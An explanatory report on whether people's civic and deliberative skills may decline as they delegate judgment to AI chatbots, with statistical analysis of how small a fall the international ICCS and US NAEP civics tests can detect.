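# Measuring Civic and Deliberative Capacity Across Populations Over Time

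## What is being measured, and what it takes to see a decline

Civic and deliberative capacity is the knowledge and skill people need to take part in governing themselves. They have to know roughly how their institutions work, judge whether a claim or an argument holds up, reason about right and wrong in public matters, and weigh reasons with people who disagree with them. Social scientists have measured parts of this for decades. They give civics tests to schoolchildren, quiz adults about politics, score people's answers to moral dilemmas, code the speeches of parliamentarians, and observe randomly selected citizens who spend a weekend discussing a public question.

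AI has given these measurements a new use. People now ask chatbots which policy is fairer, whether a politician's claim is true and what they ought to think of a neighbour's behaviour. If people often delegate these judgments instead of forming their own, they may lose the ability to judge for themselves, and a society might not notice the decline without measuring it.

### Losing a skill by delegating it

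In ethics this is usually called moral deskilling. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which deals with humans and robot swarms working together in emergencies, defines it as the erosion of "the skills and confidence needed for responsible moral agency" by systems that consistently take morally sensitive decisions away from people. Supposedly, the skills erode because people stop practicing them. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) applies the same reasoning to politics, suggesting that citizens who rely on language models to form their opinions may end up with less coherent preferences and become less able to reason independently. These claims still rest mostly on argument. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that most of the writing on moral deskilling consists of conceptual and narrative reviews, and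 the one classroom study it describes found only a modest link.

People do sometimes delegate moral judgment to chatbots. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from a single week in December 2025. Users systematically handed moral judgment to the chatbot in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. This is a rate per conversation, and it doesn't show whether those users could have made the judgment alone.

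Sharma and colleagues also argue that losing a skill matters only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on them. Someone who gets GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is no worse off. Self-government plausibly needs some skills that meet this test. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) points out that citizens already delegate lawmaking to representatives, and that this stays democratic only while citizens can still understand, criticize and replace those representatives. By that standard, voters hardly need to know how to draft a bill, but a useful instrument has to measure whether they can tell when someone is giving them a bad argument for one.

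Whether people are losing civic and deliberative capacity is an open question. The UN's scientific panel on AI concludes in its *Preliminary Report* (2026) that existing evidence on matters like civic participation captures snapshots and misses "the cumulative trajectory".

### Knowledge, skill, willingness and performance

Discussions of declining capacity tend to conflate four things: knowledge, skill, willingness and performance. Take a voter who faces a ballot measure to cap rents. Her civic knowledge is what she knows about political institutions, principles and participation, including the fact that the city has the power to set a cap. Her skill is what she can do with what she knows, such as spotting that a leaflet's comparison with another city leaves out all the new housing there. Her willingness is whether she makes the effort. Researchers can observe only her performance, which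 is the answer she gives on a particular day with whatever help she has available, and they have to infer the other three.

A lower test score can reflect less willingness to try as well as less ability. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people work through fraction problems, some of them with an AI assistant in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so pressing "skip" was a choice not to try. In the second and cleaner version of the experiment, people who had had the assistant solved 71% of the final problems and the control group solved 77%, a gap of 0.20 standard deviations. They also skipped 10% of the problems, against 7% for the control group, but this difference was not statistically significant (in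 the first version it was 20% against 11%, and significant). Because skipped problems count as unsolved, some of the six-point gap may come from people who gave up, and they would all have been counted as unable to do fractions if the test had recorded only right and wrong answers.

Performance can also stay the same or rise while skill falls, because a score reflects both the person and any tool they used. Sharma and colleagues imagine someone short of time who asks an AI system to write a public comment on a plan to clear a forest. The quality of that comment would reveal very little about the person who sent it. Something similar may already be happening in schools. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues, who used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. They estimated that after students started using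 AI, homework scores rose and closed-book exam scores fell.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) measured the error in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. They gave 124 adults logic puzzles in three phases, with help available to some of them in the middle phase only, and used each person's middle-phase performance to predict their performance in the last. For people who had asked for help, the prediction was too high by 0.22 correctly placed objects per minute, against an actual average of 3.42. For people who hadn't, it was too low by 0.15. These errors are modest, and people who chose to ask for help may have differed from the others anyway. But because the prediction was too high for users and too low for everyone else, the errors wouldn't average out as AI use spread. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that, across 97 participants,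 those who did better with AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31), so assisted performance was a poor guide even to how people ranked.

### From answers to a score

Since nobody can observe skill directly, test designers treat it as a latent trait, a quantity they estimate from the pattern of someone's answers. In the simplest model, which goes back to the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between the person's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

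P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and a person one unit above it has a 73% chance. The formula doesn't identify whose ability θ is. If a chatbot supplies the answers, the calculation gives the ability of the person plus the chatbot, and the result doesn't show that the person had help.

Reliability and validity both matter for a score in any single year. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, as opposed to luck, mood or the choice of questions. Low reliability also makes declines harder to detect. At a reliability of 0.5, a true fall of 0.2 standard deviations shows up as about 0.14 in the observed scores, and detecting it takes twice as many people as it would with a perfectly reliable score. Validity is whether the score measures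 what the researcher thinks it measures. For example, a quiz about the number of senators could be very reliable but a poor measure of whether people can judge a senator's argument.

Comparing years also requires measurement invariance, which means that a score has the same meaning across years, groups and test modes. Statisticians check whether each question tracks the trait as closely in one year as in another, and whether people of equal ability in different years have the same expected score on it. A question about a prime minister will fail the second check once she has been out of office for a decade. AI can break invariance even when the questions stay the same. Some people who would have taken an online quiz alone in 2019 will take it with a chatbot open in 2026, so the same score will no longer indicate the same ability.

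A real change in a well-behaved score can still reflect age, period or cohort effects. Age effects come with getting older, as people pick up political knowledge from elections, jobs and taxes. Period effects reach everyone alive at the time, as a war or a pandemic does. Cohort effects stay with a generation because of how it grew up. Because a person's birth year equals the survey year minus their age, give or take a birthday, no amount of data can separate the straight-line trends in the three effects without an outside assumption. A school test that always examines 14-year-olds holds age constant but can't separate period effects from cohort effects. For instance, school civics scores fell in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, but the scores alone can't show whether the cause was the pandemic or something longer-lasting about that generation.

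How soon a survey of adults could detect an effect of AI depends on which ages are affected. If chatbots weaken judgment at every age, a decline might show within a few years. If they mostly affect people who grow up with them, the adult average would barely move in the first ten years, because those people would still be perhaps a sixth of all adults.

### How large a fall has to be

Every survey average has a standard error, which is how much the average would typically vary if researchers drew the sample repeatedly. For the difference between two separate rounds with standard errors SE₁ and SE₂, it is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). When a test's rounds are linked through a limited set of repeated questions, researchers also have to add linking error, the uncertainty in that link. Testing more people doesn't reduce this error.

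The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that an instrument would find statistically significant in 80% of cases. Bloom (1995), in *Minimum Detectable Effects*, proposed the idea as a simple way to report what an experiment, such as a trial of a job training scheme, was capable of finding. With the usual conventions it is

minimum detectable change = 2.8 × standard error of the difference

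The 2.8 is the sum of two distances, 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. In a test that allows for change in either direction, a result is significant at the 5% level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true change were exactly 1.96 standard errors, estimates would scatter around that threshold and half of them would fall short of it. For 80% of them to exceed it, the true change has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. Bloom's worked example uses a test for change in one direction only, which lowers the threshold to 1.65 and the multiple to 2.49. A researcher who had committed in advance to looking only for a decline could use that smaller multiple.

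For two simple random samples, the formula in the World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* uses only the sample sizes and the spread of scores. With n people in each round, the smallest detectable change is 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations.

Suppose that 20% of a population relies heavily on AI and loses 0.2 standard deviations of skill, while everyone else's skill stays the same. Liu and colleagues found a gap of about this size, but they measured it minutes after removing the assistant and don't know whether it lasts, so the figure is used here only for scale. The population average falls by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 standard deviations, or 4 points on a test with a standard deviation of 100 points.

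| People in each round | Minimum detectable change (standard deviations) | Chance of detecting a true fall of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 15% |
| 2,000 | 0.089 | 24% |
| 5,000 | 0.056 | 52% |
| 9,800 | 0.040 | 80% |

A survey of 1,000 people, a normal size for an opinion poll, would miss the fall about six times in seven. When it did detect the fall, it would overstate its size. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains that an estimate needs to be only about 70% as large as the minimum detectable effect to be statistically significant. Here that is 0.088 standard deviations, which is still more than twice the true fall.

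These sample sizes are best cases. Bloom notes that his equations assume a simple random sample, but school tests usually sample whole classes, and classmates tend to have similar scores. With 25 pupils to a class and a fifth of the variation in scores lying between classes, the 9,800 in the last row becomes about 57,000. The 20% share of people who rely heavily on AI is also an assumption. If the share were 5%, the average would fall by 0.01 standard deviations, and detecting that would take some 157,000 people per round even with simple random sampling. If the share were 20% but the other 80% gained 0.05 standard deviations, from better schooling or from using AI well, the average wouldn't change.

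The same loss is easier to detect within the affected subgroup. Suppose a survey has 2,000 people per round, of whom 400 rely heavily on AI. The minimum detectable change among those 400 is just under 0.2, so the survey has about an 80% chance of detecting their loss but a 24% chance of detecting the fall in the overall average. Researchers can't easily identify a comparable group in earlier rounds, because a round from 2016 contains no heavy users and the people who later became heavy users may have been different to begin with. They need either a panel, which surveys the same people each round, or a stand-in for heavy use, such as age, that both rounds recorded.

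The lower tail of the scores can also reveal a decline if the loss is concentrated there. If the 20% who lose 0.2 standard deviations are the weakest fifth of the population, the average falls by 0.04 as before, but the share of people below the old 10th percentile rises from 10% to 14%. A survey of 2,000 people per round would detect that rise more than nine times in ten. If heavy users are spread evenly across the range of ability, the share rises only to 10.8%, which is harder to detect than the fall in the average. Liu and colleagues suggest, as a possibility and not a finding, that students with fewer academic resources may be the most vulnerable.

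To reveal a decline, an instrument must meet three requirements. Its minimum detectable change must be smaller than the fall one could reasonably expect. Researchers must also use it often enough to show when the decline began. If skill fell by 0.01 standard deviations a year, the loss would take about nine years to reach the minimum detectable change of a survey of 2,000 people per round, and two rounds alone couldn't show whether the fall began before or after AI. Finally, the instrument must separate a person's own judgment from help given by AI. A large annual survey that people fill in at home with a chatbot open can't do this, however small its standard error.

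## International tests of school students' civic knowledge

The International Association for the Evaluation of Educational Achievement (IEA) has tested what schoolchildren know about politics since 1971. IEA is a cooperative of research institutes and government agencies that also runs international tests of reading, maths and science. Its current civics test, the International Civic and Citizenship Education Study (ICCS), covers eighth-grade students, who are about 14. ICCS first ran in 2009, then in 2016 and 2022, and will run again in 2027. Average scores rose between 2009 and 2016, but by 2022 they had fallen almost to their 2009 level. The fall came before chatbots, but the published figures are detailed enough to calculate the smallest decline such a test could detect.

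### Which surveys can be compared

*Education for Citizenship in Times of Global Challenge* (Schulz, Ainley and colleagues, 2025), the revised international report on ICCS 2022, describes how the test developed. In 1971, 14-year-olds in nine countries answered 47 multiple-choice questions. In 1999, IEA's Civic Education Study (CIVED) gave 38 multiple-choice questions to 14-year-olds in 28 countries, and soon afterwards 17- and 18-year-olds in 16 countries took a 42-question test.

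Every 14-year-old in CIVED answered the same questions. For ICCS 2009, the designers wrote 80 questions, spread them over overlapping booklets and gave each student one booklet. They also widened the content and put more weight on reasoning. Because of these changes, Schulz and colleagues think 1999 and 2009 can be compared only in limited ways. *Scaling procedures for ICCS test items* (2011), a chapter of the 2009 technical report, covers an estimate of the change since 1999, but only for "civic content knowledge", which is narrower than the full ICCS score.

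The gap between girls and boys shows why the 1999 and 2009 results are hard to compare. In 1999 the gap was statistically significant in only one of the 28 countries, while in 2009 girls scored higher in nearly every country. Girls may have pulled ahead in those ten years, or the newer test may reward something they are better at. We can't tell which from the scores. Trends in the full score can be tracked only from 2009.

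### What the score means

In 2009 the ICCS researchers set the average of the participating countries at 500 points and the standard deviation at 100, and they have reported later rounds on the same scale. They use the Rasch model, but a question's published difficulty is the score at which a student has a 62% chance of getting it right, rather than the usual 50%.

Three questions from 2022 show the range of difficulty. In an easy one, at 294 points, students read a national park's rules and identified their purpose, and 91% answered correctly. A medium-difficulty question, at 461 points, was about why someone in a democracy would join a political party. *Education for Citizenship in Times of Global Challenge* (2023), the report's first edition, prints the options. The correct answer was to take part in activities that influence government policy, and one wrong answer was to decide on criminals'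 sentences. On average 69% chose correctly, ranging from 49% in Colombia to 89% in Poland. In a hard question, students read a definition of fake news and had to write down two ways it could harm a democracy. About 66% gave at least one, but only 21% gave two, which puts a full answer at 690 points.

The researchers divide the scale into levels, with boundaries at 311, 395, 479 and 563 points:

| Level | Score | What students typically can do | Share of students in 2022 |
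|---|---|---|---|
| A | 563 and above | Evaluate policies and justify a position | 31% |
| B | 479 to 562 | Explain how institutions connect, such as what a parliament is for | 31% |
| C | 395 to 478 | Grasp basic principles and judge what is fair in familiar settings | 24% |
| D | 311 to 394 | Recognize concrete features of democracy | 12% |
| Below D | Under 311 | Answer only the easiest questions | 3% |

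Going by the published questions, a ten-point fall in the average score on the scale would lower the share of students who correctly answer a question of middling difficulty by about two percentage points, for example from 60% to 58%.

Schulz and colleagues class 70% of the 2022 questions as "reasoning and applying" and the rest as "knowing". Most are still multiple choice, and none requires students to develop an argument at length. The two questions that come closest are about a sports club with 80 members, where someone has suggested that a vote should count only if at least 50 of them take part. Students had to give one reason for the rule and one against it. One acceptable reason for it was that the result would be more likely to represent the members, and one against it was that people might feel unfairly pressured to vote. On average, 41% of students gave an acceptable reason for the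 rule and 29% gave one against it. National results ranged from 22% to 80% on the first question and from 11% to 69% on the second.

Giving reasons on both sides is part of deliberation, and these questions seem well designed to test it. But there are only two of them, both call for short answers, and neither involves responding to another person's objection. They also belonged to a computer-only module that was new in 2022, so they have no trend yet. The scoring of written answers is also looser. Two people in each country independently scored about 100 students' booklets, and the researchers kept a written question in the analysis if the two agreed at least 60% of the time. Students' ability to argue both sides could therefore fall a long way before the overall score changed.

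### The rise and the fall

Eleven countries have comparable results for all three rounds. Their average rose from 510 in 2009 to 527 in 2016, then fell to 513 in 2022. Croatia and the Netherlands have comparable results for 2016 and 2022 only, so 13 countries have results for the most recent change. The last column of the table shows the minimum detectable change, which is 2.8 times the standard error.

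| Country | 2009 | 2016 | 2022 | Change, 2016 to 2022 | Standard error of the change | Minimum detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 538 | 564 | 529 | −35 | 4.4 | 12 |
| Colombia | 462 | 482 | 452 | −30 | 5.7 | 16 |
| Bulgaria | 466 | 485 | 456 | −29 | 7.6 | 21 |
| Slovenia | 516 | 532 | 504 | −28 | 4.3 | 12 |
| Sweden | 537 | 579 | 565 | −15 | 5.2 | 15 |
| Netherlands | – | 523 | 508 | −15 | 6.7 | 19 |
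| Lithuania | 505 | 518 | 509 | −9 | 5.7 | 16 |
| Latvia | 482 | 492 | 490 | −2 | 5.0 | 14 |
| Malta | 490 | 491 | 490 | −2 | 8.3 | 23 |
| Estonia | 525 | 546 | 545 | −1 | 6.8 | 19 |
| Italy | 531 | 524 | 523 | −1 | 5.1 | 14 |
| Croatia | – | 531 | 531 | 0 | 4.5 | 13 |
| Taiwan | 559 | 581 | 583 | +2 | 4.6 | 13 |
| Average of the 13 | – | 527 | 514 | −13 | 3.0 | 8 |

(Because of rounding, some changes are a point more or less than the difference between the scores beside them.) The six largest falls are statistically significant, and no country had a significant rise.

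Published figures for the average fall differ. IEA released the first edition of the report on 28 November 2023 and found errors in it. The revised edition of *ICCS 2022 International Report*, published in February 2024 and listed by IEA as Schulz, Ainley and colleagues (2023), has six pages of corrections. Its text still gives the average fall as 11 points, while the table beside it gives 13. The 13 countries' changes average 12.7 points, so the table is right. The main finding doesn't depend on these differences, since IEA (2023) also reported six falls and no rises at the launch, but point figures in news coverage from that week are worth checking.

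The average also doesn't fully show what happened to weaker students. In the 13 countries, the share at Level D or below rose from 9% to 13%. If every student in a country had lost the same number of points, the share would have risen only to about 11%, assuming a roughly bell-shaped distribution of scores. The clearest case is Estonia, where the average barely moved but the share of students at Level D or below doubled from 3% to 6%, a statistically significant increase.

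### How small a fall ICCS can detect

A typical country tests a few thousand students, so its average has sampling error. Comparing two rounds adds linking error, because researchers have to separate changes in the students from changes in the test. Of the 141 questions in 2022, 55 were trend items also used in 2016, and 26 of those dated back to 2009.

The trend items shifted in difficulty by different amounts between 2016 and 2022. A question about emergency powers might become easier after a pandemic, for instance, while a question about newspapers becomes harder as fewer families read them. If every item had become harder by exactly the same amount, researchers could be confident that students had become weaker by that amount. Because the shifts vary, a different set of 55 trend items would have given a somewhat different average shift, and linking error measures how different it might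 have been.

The published figures make it possible to work out how large this error is. The 13-country average has a sampling error of 0.9 points in 2016 and 1.1 in 2022. Together these give √(0.9² + 1.1²) = 1.4, but the published standard error of the change is 3.0. If linking error accounts for the rest, it is

√(3.0² − 1.4²) ≈ 2.6 points

The same value, 2.6, reproduces the standard errors for individual countries. Norway's sampling errors are 2.2 and 2.8, and √(2.2² + 2.8² + 2.6²) = 4.4, matching the table.

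With a standard error of 3.0, the minimum detectable change in the 13-country average is 8.4 points. Even if IEA tested every eighth-grader in all 13 countries, the minimum would still be about 7 points. More trend items would reduce linking error, but only roughly with the square root of their number. Halving it would take about 220 trend items, more than the whole 2022 test contained.

In the earlier example of heavy AI use, the average score falls by 4 points. ICCS would have roughly a one in four chance of detecting a fall of that size in the 13-country average, and about a one in seven chance in Slovenia, which has the smallest standard error of the 13 countries. For the average to fall by 8.4 points, the 20% of students who are heavy users would each have to lose 0.42 standard deviations, about twice the loss assumed in the example. If half of all students relied heavily on AI, each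 of them would have to lose only 0.17 standard deviations.

For single countries, the minimum detectable change ranges from 12 to 23 points, so a result of "no significant change" is weak evidence that nothing changed. Lithuania's score, for example, fell by 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 20 to a rise of 2.

Average changes since 2009 are less certain than their published standard errors suggest. The country figures imply a linking error of about 3.1 points between 2009 and 2016 and about 4.1 between 2009 and 2022, as expected if the errors in the two links add up. Yet the published standard error for the average change is only 1.7 in both cases, which matches the result of pooling the countries' standard errors as if they were independent. Linking error isn't independent across countries. A mistake in the link moves every country in the same direction, so averaging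 over more countries doesn't remove it.

Schulz and colleagues describe civic knowledge in 2022 as similar to 2009, based on 15 countries whose average went from 509 to 511. Adding linking error back raises the standard error of this change to about 4.3, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 10. The 17-point rise between 2009 and 2016 remains significant with or without linking error.

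Because linking error is shared, it largely cancels when researchers compare the trends of two groups. The gap between girls and boys in the 13 countries went from 29 points in 2016 to 27 in 2022. The standard error of that change is 1.8, compared with 3.0 for the change in the overall average, so the minimum detectable change in the gap is about 5 points. ICCS is therefore better at detecting that one group is falling behind another than at detecting a decline among all students. Researchers could use it to compare countries where students took up AI quickly with countries where they didn't, although such countries will differ in many other ways.

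### The move from paper to computer

Every student took ICCS on paper until 2022, when 18 of the 24 participants (22 countries and two German states) switched to computers and the other six stayed on paper. The switch could distort the trend in scores, because students with the same knowledge may score higher or lower on a computer than on paper.

To measure the effect, 11 of the countries that switched also gave the paper version to a separate, equivalent group of students, about 15,000 in all. Students who took the paper version generally scored slightly lower. The researchers used the paper results to link the 2022 scores to those from 2016, and they adjusted the scores of the countries that had stayed on paper by less than five points.

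The correction seems sensible, and nothing suggests that the switch to computers caused the falls. A mode effect of a few points is unlikely to explain Norway's 35-point fall. But the correction uses the average effect in the 11 countries, and the effect varied between them, so the trend for a particular country may be a few points off. An error of that size matters little for the falls in 2022, but it matters a good deal when trying to detect a loss of four points.

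The 2022 test also had a smaller share of questions about institutions than the 2016 test and a larger share about principles and participation, partly because its designers reclassified some questions and added material on sustainability. The trend items keep the scale the same across tests, as long as the new questions measure the same trait as the old ones. The researchers checked this for the questions on sustainability and global citizenship and decided they could stay on the common scale.

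### Explaining the fall

Testing for the 2022 study began in late February and ended in September, with Brazil, though most of it took place in the first half of the year. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after testing had ended, so the fall in scores can't be explained by students delegating homework or opinions to chatbots.

Older technologies such as phones and social media remain a possible explanation, since they spread over the same period and a test held every six years can't rule them out. IEA reports that students' use of the internet as a weekly source of political and social information didn't increase internationally between 2016 and 2022. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because it covers how many students used the internet for news, not what they saw there or how carefully they read it.

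The pandemic is the most obvious possible cause of the decline in civics scores. Schools closed or changed how they taught in many countries, and students' scores fell in other subjects too. Schulz and colleagues point to IEA's own reading test for fourth-graders, where scores fell between 2016 and 2021 in 21 of 32 countries and rose in only three. Scores on the US national civics test also fell in 2022. It would be surprising if the loss that affected reading had not affected civics too.

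Lost lessons explain the pattern across countries less well. In the spring of 2020, when most of these students were in sixth grade, Italy closed its schools for months while Sweden kept them open for that age group. Italy's civics score then fell by 1 point and Sweden's by 15. If lost lessons fully explained the declines, one would expect Italy's score to have fallen more than Sweden's. However, two countries are weak evidence, and school closures were only one part of the disruption.

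Another possibility is that the 2016 results were unusually high. Five of the six countries whose scores fell significantly had taken part in all three rounds, and scores in all five had risen significantly between 2009 and 2016. An error in linking the 2016 test could produce this rise and fall, but it would have to be about five times its estimated size to account for all of it, so it probably explains only a small part. A real peak around 2016 is harder to rule out. For example, schools might have taught more civics in those years and then cut back.

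With six years between rounds, nobody can tell whether scores held steady until 2020 and then dropped or had been drifting down since 2017. The pandemic probably contributed to the fall. Schulz and colleagues note that the fall coincided with the worst disruption to schooling, but say that "it is not possible to determine the nature or magnitude" of the connection.

### The 2027 round

The next round will be the first to test students who grew up with chatbots. The eighth-graders tested in the northern spring of 2027 were nine or ten when ChatGPT came out. According to IEA's *ICCS 2027*, countries in the northern hemisphere will test between March and May 2027 and those in the southern hemisphere between September and November. IEA plans to publish the international report in 2028.

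The list of participants has 28 education systems, including 18 of the 20 countries whose 2022 samples met IEA's standards. Of the 13 countries in the table above, only Colombia is missing. The United States, Britain, India and Japan aren't taking part. If linking error is about the same as last time, the minimum detectable change in the average will again be about 8 points, despite the extra countries.

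The 2022 round is a good baseline because none of its students had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, but it came so soon after the pandemic that later changes will be hard to interpret. Suppose that without AI the average would have recovered by 10 points by 2027, and that students' reliance on AI lowers it by 6. ICCS would then record a rise of about 4 points, too small to be significant. Readers would naturally conclude that civics scores had stagnated after the pandemic, and nobody could tell from the scores alone that AI had taken away more than half of the recovery. A fall in 2027 would also be ambiguous, since it might continue a decline that began before 2022.

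Every participant will take the 2027 test on a computer, with scenarios that imitate the websites and social media students use. This format matches how young people now encounter politics, but it makes test security more important. ICCS scores reflect what students can do unaided only if they cannot open a chatbot during the test, which was easier to guarantee on paper. Countries that used paper in 2022 will also be switching to computers, so comparing their results over time will require another correction.

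Twelve of the education systems will also test eleventh-graders. IEA last tested upper-secondary students across countries around 2000, so there will be no recent results to compare with theirs. The eleventh-grade results, due in 2029, could still help, because these students will have been about 12 or 13 when ChatGPT appeared and can be compared with eighth-graders who encountered it at a younger age. But the older students will also have had three more years of school, and a single round of testing can't separate the effect of schooling from the effect of growing up with AI.

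## The United States national civics test

The United States isn't taking part in ICCS in 2027, but it tests civics through the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme also known as the Nation's Report Card. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) runs the tests. The National Assessment Governing Board (NAGB), whose members the education secretary appoints, decides what they cover and when they take place. The current eighth-grade civics test has results from six rounds between 1998 and 2022. In 2022 the average score fell by 2 points, the first significant fall at that grade. A seventh round took place in early 2026. Its results are due in 2027 and will be the first from American students who had access to chatbots.

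### A test without individual scores

About 7,800 students from some 410 schools took the 2022 test, according to The Nation's Report Card's *Explore Results for the 2022 NAEP Civics Assessment*. NCES samples schools and then students within them. Each student spends about an hour on multiple-choice and written questions and sees only part of the full set. This lets the test cover more civics than one student could get through in an hour, but no student answers enough questions for a dependable score. NAEP estimates averages for groups and produces no individual scores, as NCES's *Interpreting NAEP Civics Results* explains. The results have no consequences for the students who take the test.

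LAist's *Latest National Test Results Underscore Declining Knowledge Of US History And Civics* describes two of the 2022 questions. One gave the electoral and popular votes for three candidates in an invented presidential election and asked which of four statements about the results was true. Only 45% of students chose correctly. The other asked for rules to stop students in the hallways at lunchtime from disrupting classes, and 69% gave a complete answer that explained how their rules would work for students and teachers. The lunchtime question is closer to deliberation because students had to consider two groups' interests, but nobody challenged their answers.

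NAEP civics scores run from 0 to 300. According to the Nation's Report Card's *About the NAEP Civics Assessment*, the average was set at 150 and the standard deviation at 35 in 1998. Four in five students score between about 100 and 190. The three achievement levels are Basic, Proficient and Advanced. Proficient starts 28 points above the 2022 average and doesn't mean "at grade level". In 2022, 22% of students reached Proficient and 31% fell short of Basic. NCES still uses the levels on a trial basis and advises caution in using them.

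### The results since 1998

The averages below come from NCES's *Average National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) civics scale score*. The last column is 2.8 times the standard error of the change since the previous round.

| Year | Average score | Standard error | Share below Basic | Minimum detectable change since previous round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 150 | 0.7 | 30% | – |
| 2006 | 150 | 0.8 | 30% | 3.0 |
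| 2010 | 151 | 0.8 | 28% | 3.2 |
| 2014 | 154 | 1.1 | 26% | 3.8 |
| 2018 | 153 | 0.9 | 27% | 4.0 |
| 2022 | 150 | 0.6 | 31% | 3.0 |

The rounded averages for 2018 and 2022 differ by 3 points, but NCES calculates changes from unrounded scores and reports a 2-point fall, so the fall must have been between 2.0 and 2.5 points. That is 0.06 or 0.07 standard deviations, about half the average fall in ICCS between 2016 and 2022. A student at the 50th percentile in 2018 who lost 2 points would have dropped to about the 48th.

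The standard error of the change is √(0.9² + 0.6²) = 1.08 points, so the minimum detectable change is 3.0 points, or 0.09 standard deviations. The test detected a smaller fall because the threshold for significance is lower, at 2.1 points. In the earlier example of heavy AI use, where the population average falls by 0.04 standard deviations, the NAEP average would fall by 1.4 points. An equally precise comparison would have about a one in four chance of detecting that fall.

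The 2022 test sampled 7,800 students, but its average is only about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 3,200 students measured without error, because the students were clustered in schools and each answered only part of the test.

The Nation's Report Card's *Average Scores* reports significant falls at the 10th, 25th and 50th percentiles and none at the 75th or 90th. This pattern is only weak evidence that scores fell more among weaker students than stronger ones. In rounded figures, scores fell by 3 points at each of the lower three percentiles, 2 points at the 75th and 1 point at the 90th. The falls at the 10th and 90th percentiles differ by 2 points, with a standard error of about 2. The increase in the share of students below Basic, from 27% to 31%, is better evidence of a decline among weaker students. Before rounding, that increase was about 3 percentage points, at least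 two and a half times its standard error.

The average score in 2022 was back at its 1998 level, as news coverage often noted, but White, Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander students all had higher rounded averages than in 1998. Hispanic students gained 14 points. The overall average was no higher because the mix of students had changed. The Nation's Report Card's *Student Group Scores and Score Gaps* notes that the White share shrank and the Hispanic share grew. Hispanic students still scored 19 points lower than White students on average. The same shift could explain only a little of the fall since 2018, because each percentage-point shift from White to Hispanic students lowers the average by about 0.2 points.

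### Why scores fell in 2022

NCES gave the 2022 test between January and March, at least eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so chatbots of that kind can't have caused this decline either.

Chance is harder to rule out. The fall was only about two standard errors, and 2022 was the fifth time NCES could compare an eighth-grade round with the one before. If true scores had never changed, the chance of at least one significant fall in five comparisons would have been roughly 12%. NCES used the same seven blocks of questions in 2018 and 2022, so changes to the test can't explain the fall, but a different set of questions might have given a different result. If the published standard errors leave out this source of uncertainty, called linking error, and it is as large as in ICCS relative to the spread of scores, the standard error of the change rises from 1.1 to 1.4 points and the fall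 is no longer significant.

Schools that refuse to take part are another source of error. In 2022, only 34% of the private schools first sampled agreed to participate, compared with 91% of public schools, according to The Nation's Report Card. The overall participation rate was 87%, so private schools probably account for about 7% of students in the sample. At that share, a 10-point error in their average would move the national average by 0.7 points.

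Still, a real fall seems more likely than not, because scores also fell in other subjects and other countries. The size of the fall is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from almost nothing to a little over 4 points.

The pandemic is the most obvious possible explanation. In The Nation's Report Card's *Survey Questionnaire Results*, 74% of the students tested remembered learning remotely at some point in the 2020–21 school year. Among those students, 75% of the highest-scoring quarter had live video lessons every day, compared with 40% of the lowest-scoring quarter. This is consistent with a pandemic effect, though the stronger students may well have had better support before 2020.

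Some of the decline may have started before the pandemic. US history scores fell by 9 points between 2014 and 2022, according to Chalkbeat's *National history scores continue to fall*, and about 4 of those points were lost by 2018. In an EdSource article republished by LAist, Martin West, a NAGB member and education researcher at Harvard, said it would be a mistake to blame everything on the pandemic. CSBA's *The Nation's Report Card details long-term trends in math and reading* describes a study from Stanford, Harvard and Dartmouth in which reading scores fell as much in the years before the pandemic as during it. In civics, the 10th percentile score fell from 110 in 2014 to 107 in 2018 and 104 in 2022. The drop from 2014 to 2018 isn't statistically significant, so civics scores alone can't show when the decline began, but they are compatible with weaker students scoring lower before schools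 closed.

Lost teaching time is another popular explanation. West and Alberto Carvalho, then head of the Los Angeles schools and also on the board, said schools had put reading and maths ahead of subjects like civics. The Nation's Report Card's *2022 NAEP Civics Assessment* reports that only 49% of eighth-graders said they were taking a class mainly about civics in 2022. The history test allows a rough check on how much such classes matter. District Administration reports that the share of students taking a class mainly about US history fell from 72% in 2018 to 68% in 2022, and that students in such classes scored 12 to 14 points higher than the rest. Even if the classes caused that whole difference, a four-point drop in enrolment would lower the average by about half a point, a tenth of the 5-point fall in history. This calculation doesn't cover lost lessons in elementary school, which could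 matter more.

Lesley Muldoon, NAGB's executive director, suggested weak reading comprehension as an explanation for the lower scores. Students have to read the civics questions, so a decline in reading could lower civics scores even if students knew as much about government as before. Researchers would need reading scores for the same students to separate the effect of reading from that of civic knowledge. The distinction matters to anyone using the score to measure civic knowledge alone, though it may not matter much for self-government, since voters also have to read.

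### Effort on a test that doesn't count

Students who know that nobody will see their scores may not try hard. If the same share of students make little effort in every round, the average is too low but the trend is still accurate. Low effort can explain a fall in scores only if it has become more common.

Suppose a student who stops trying scores one standard deviation, or 34 points, lower than they could. For the average to fall by 2 points, six more students in every hundred would have to stop trying. That would be a large change over four years, but not impossible after a pandemic. It would also tend to push more students below Basic, and more students did score below Basic.

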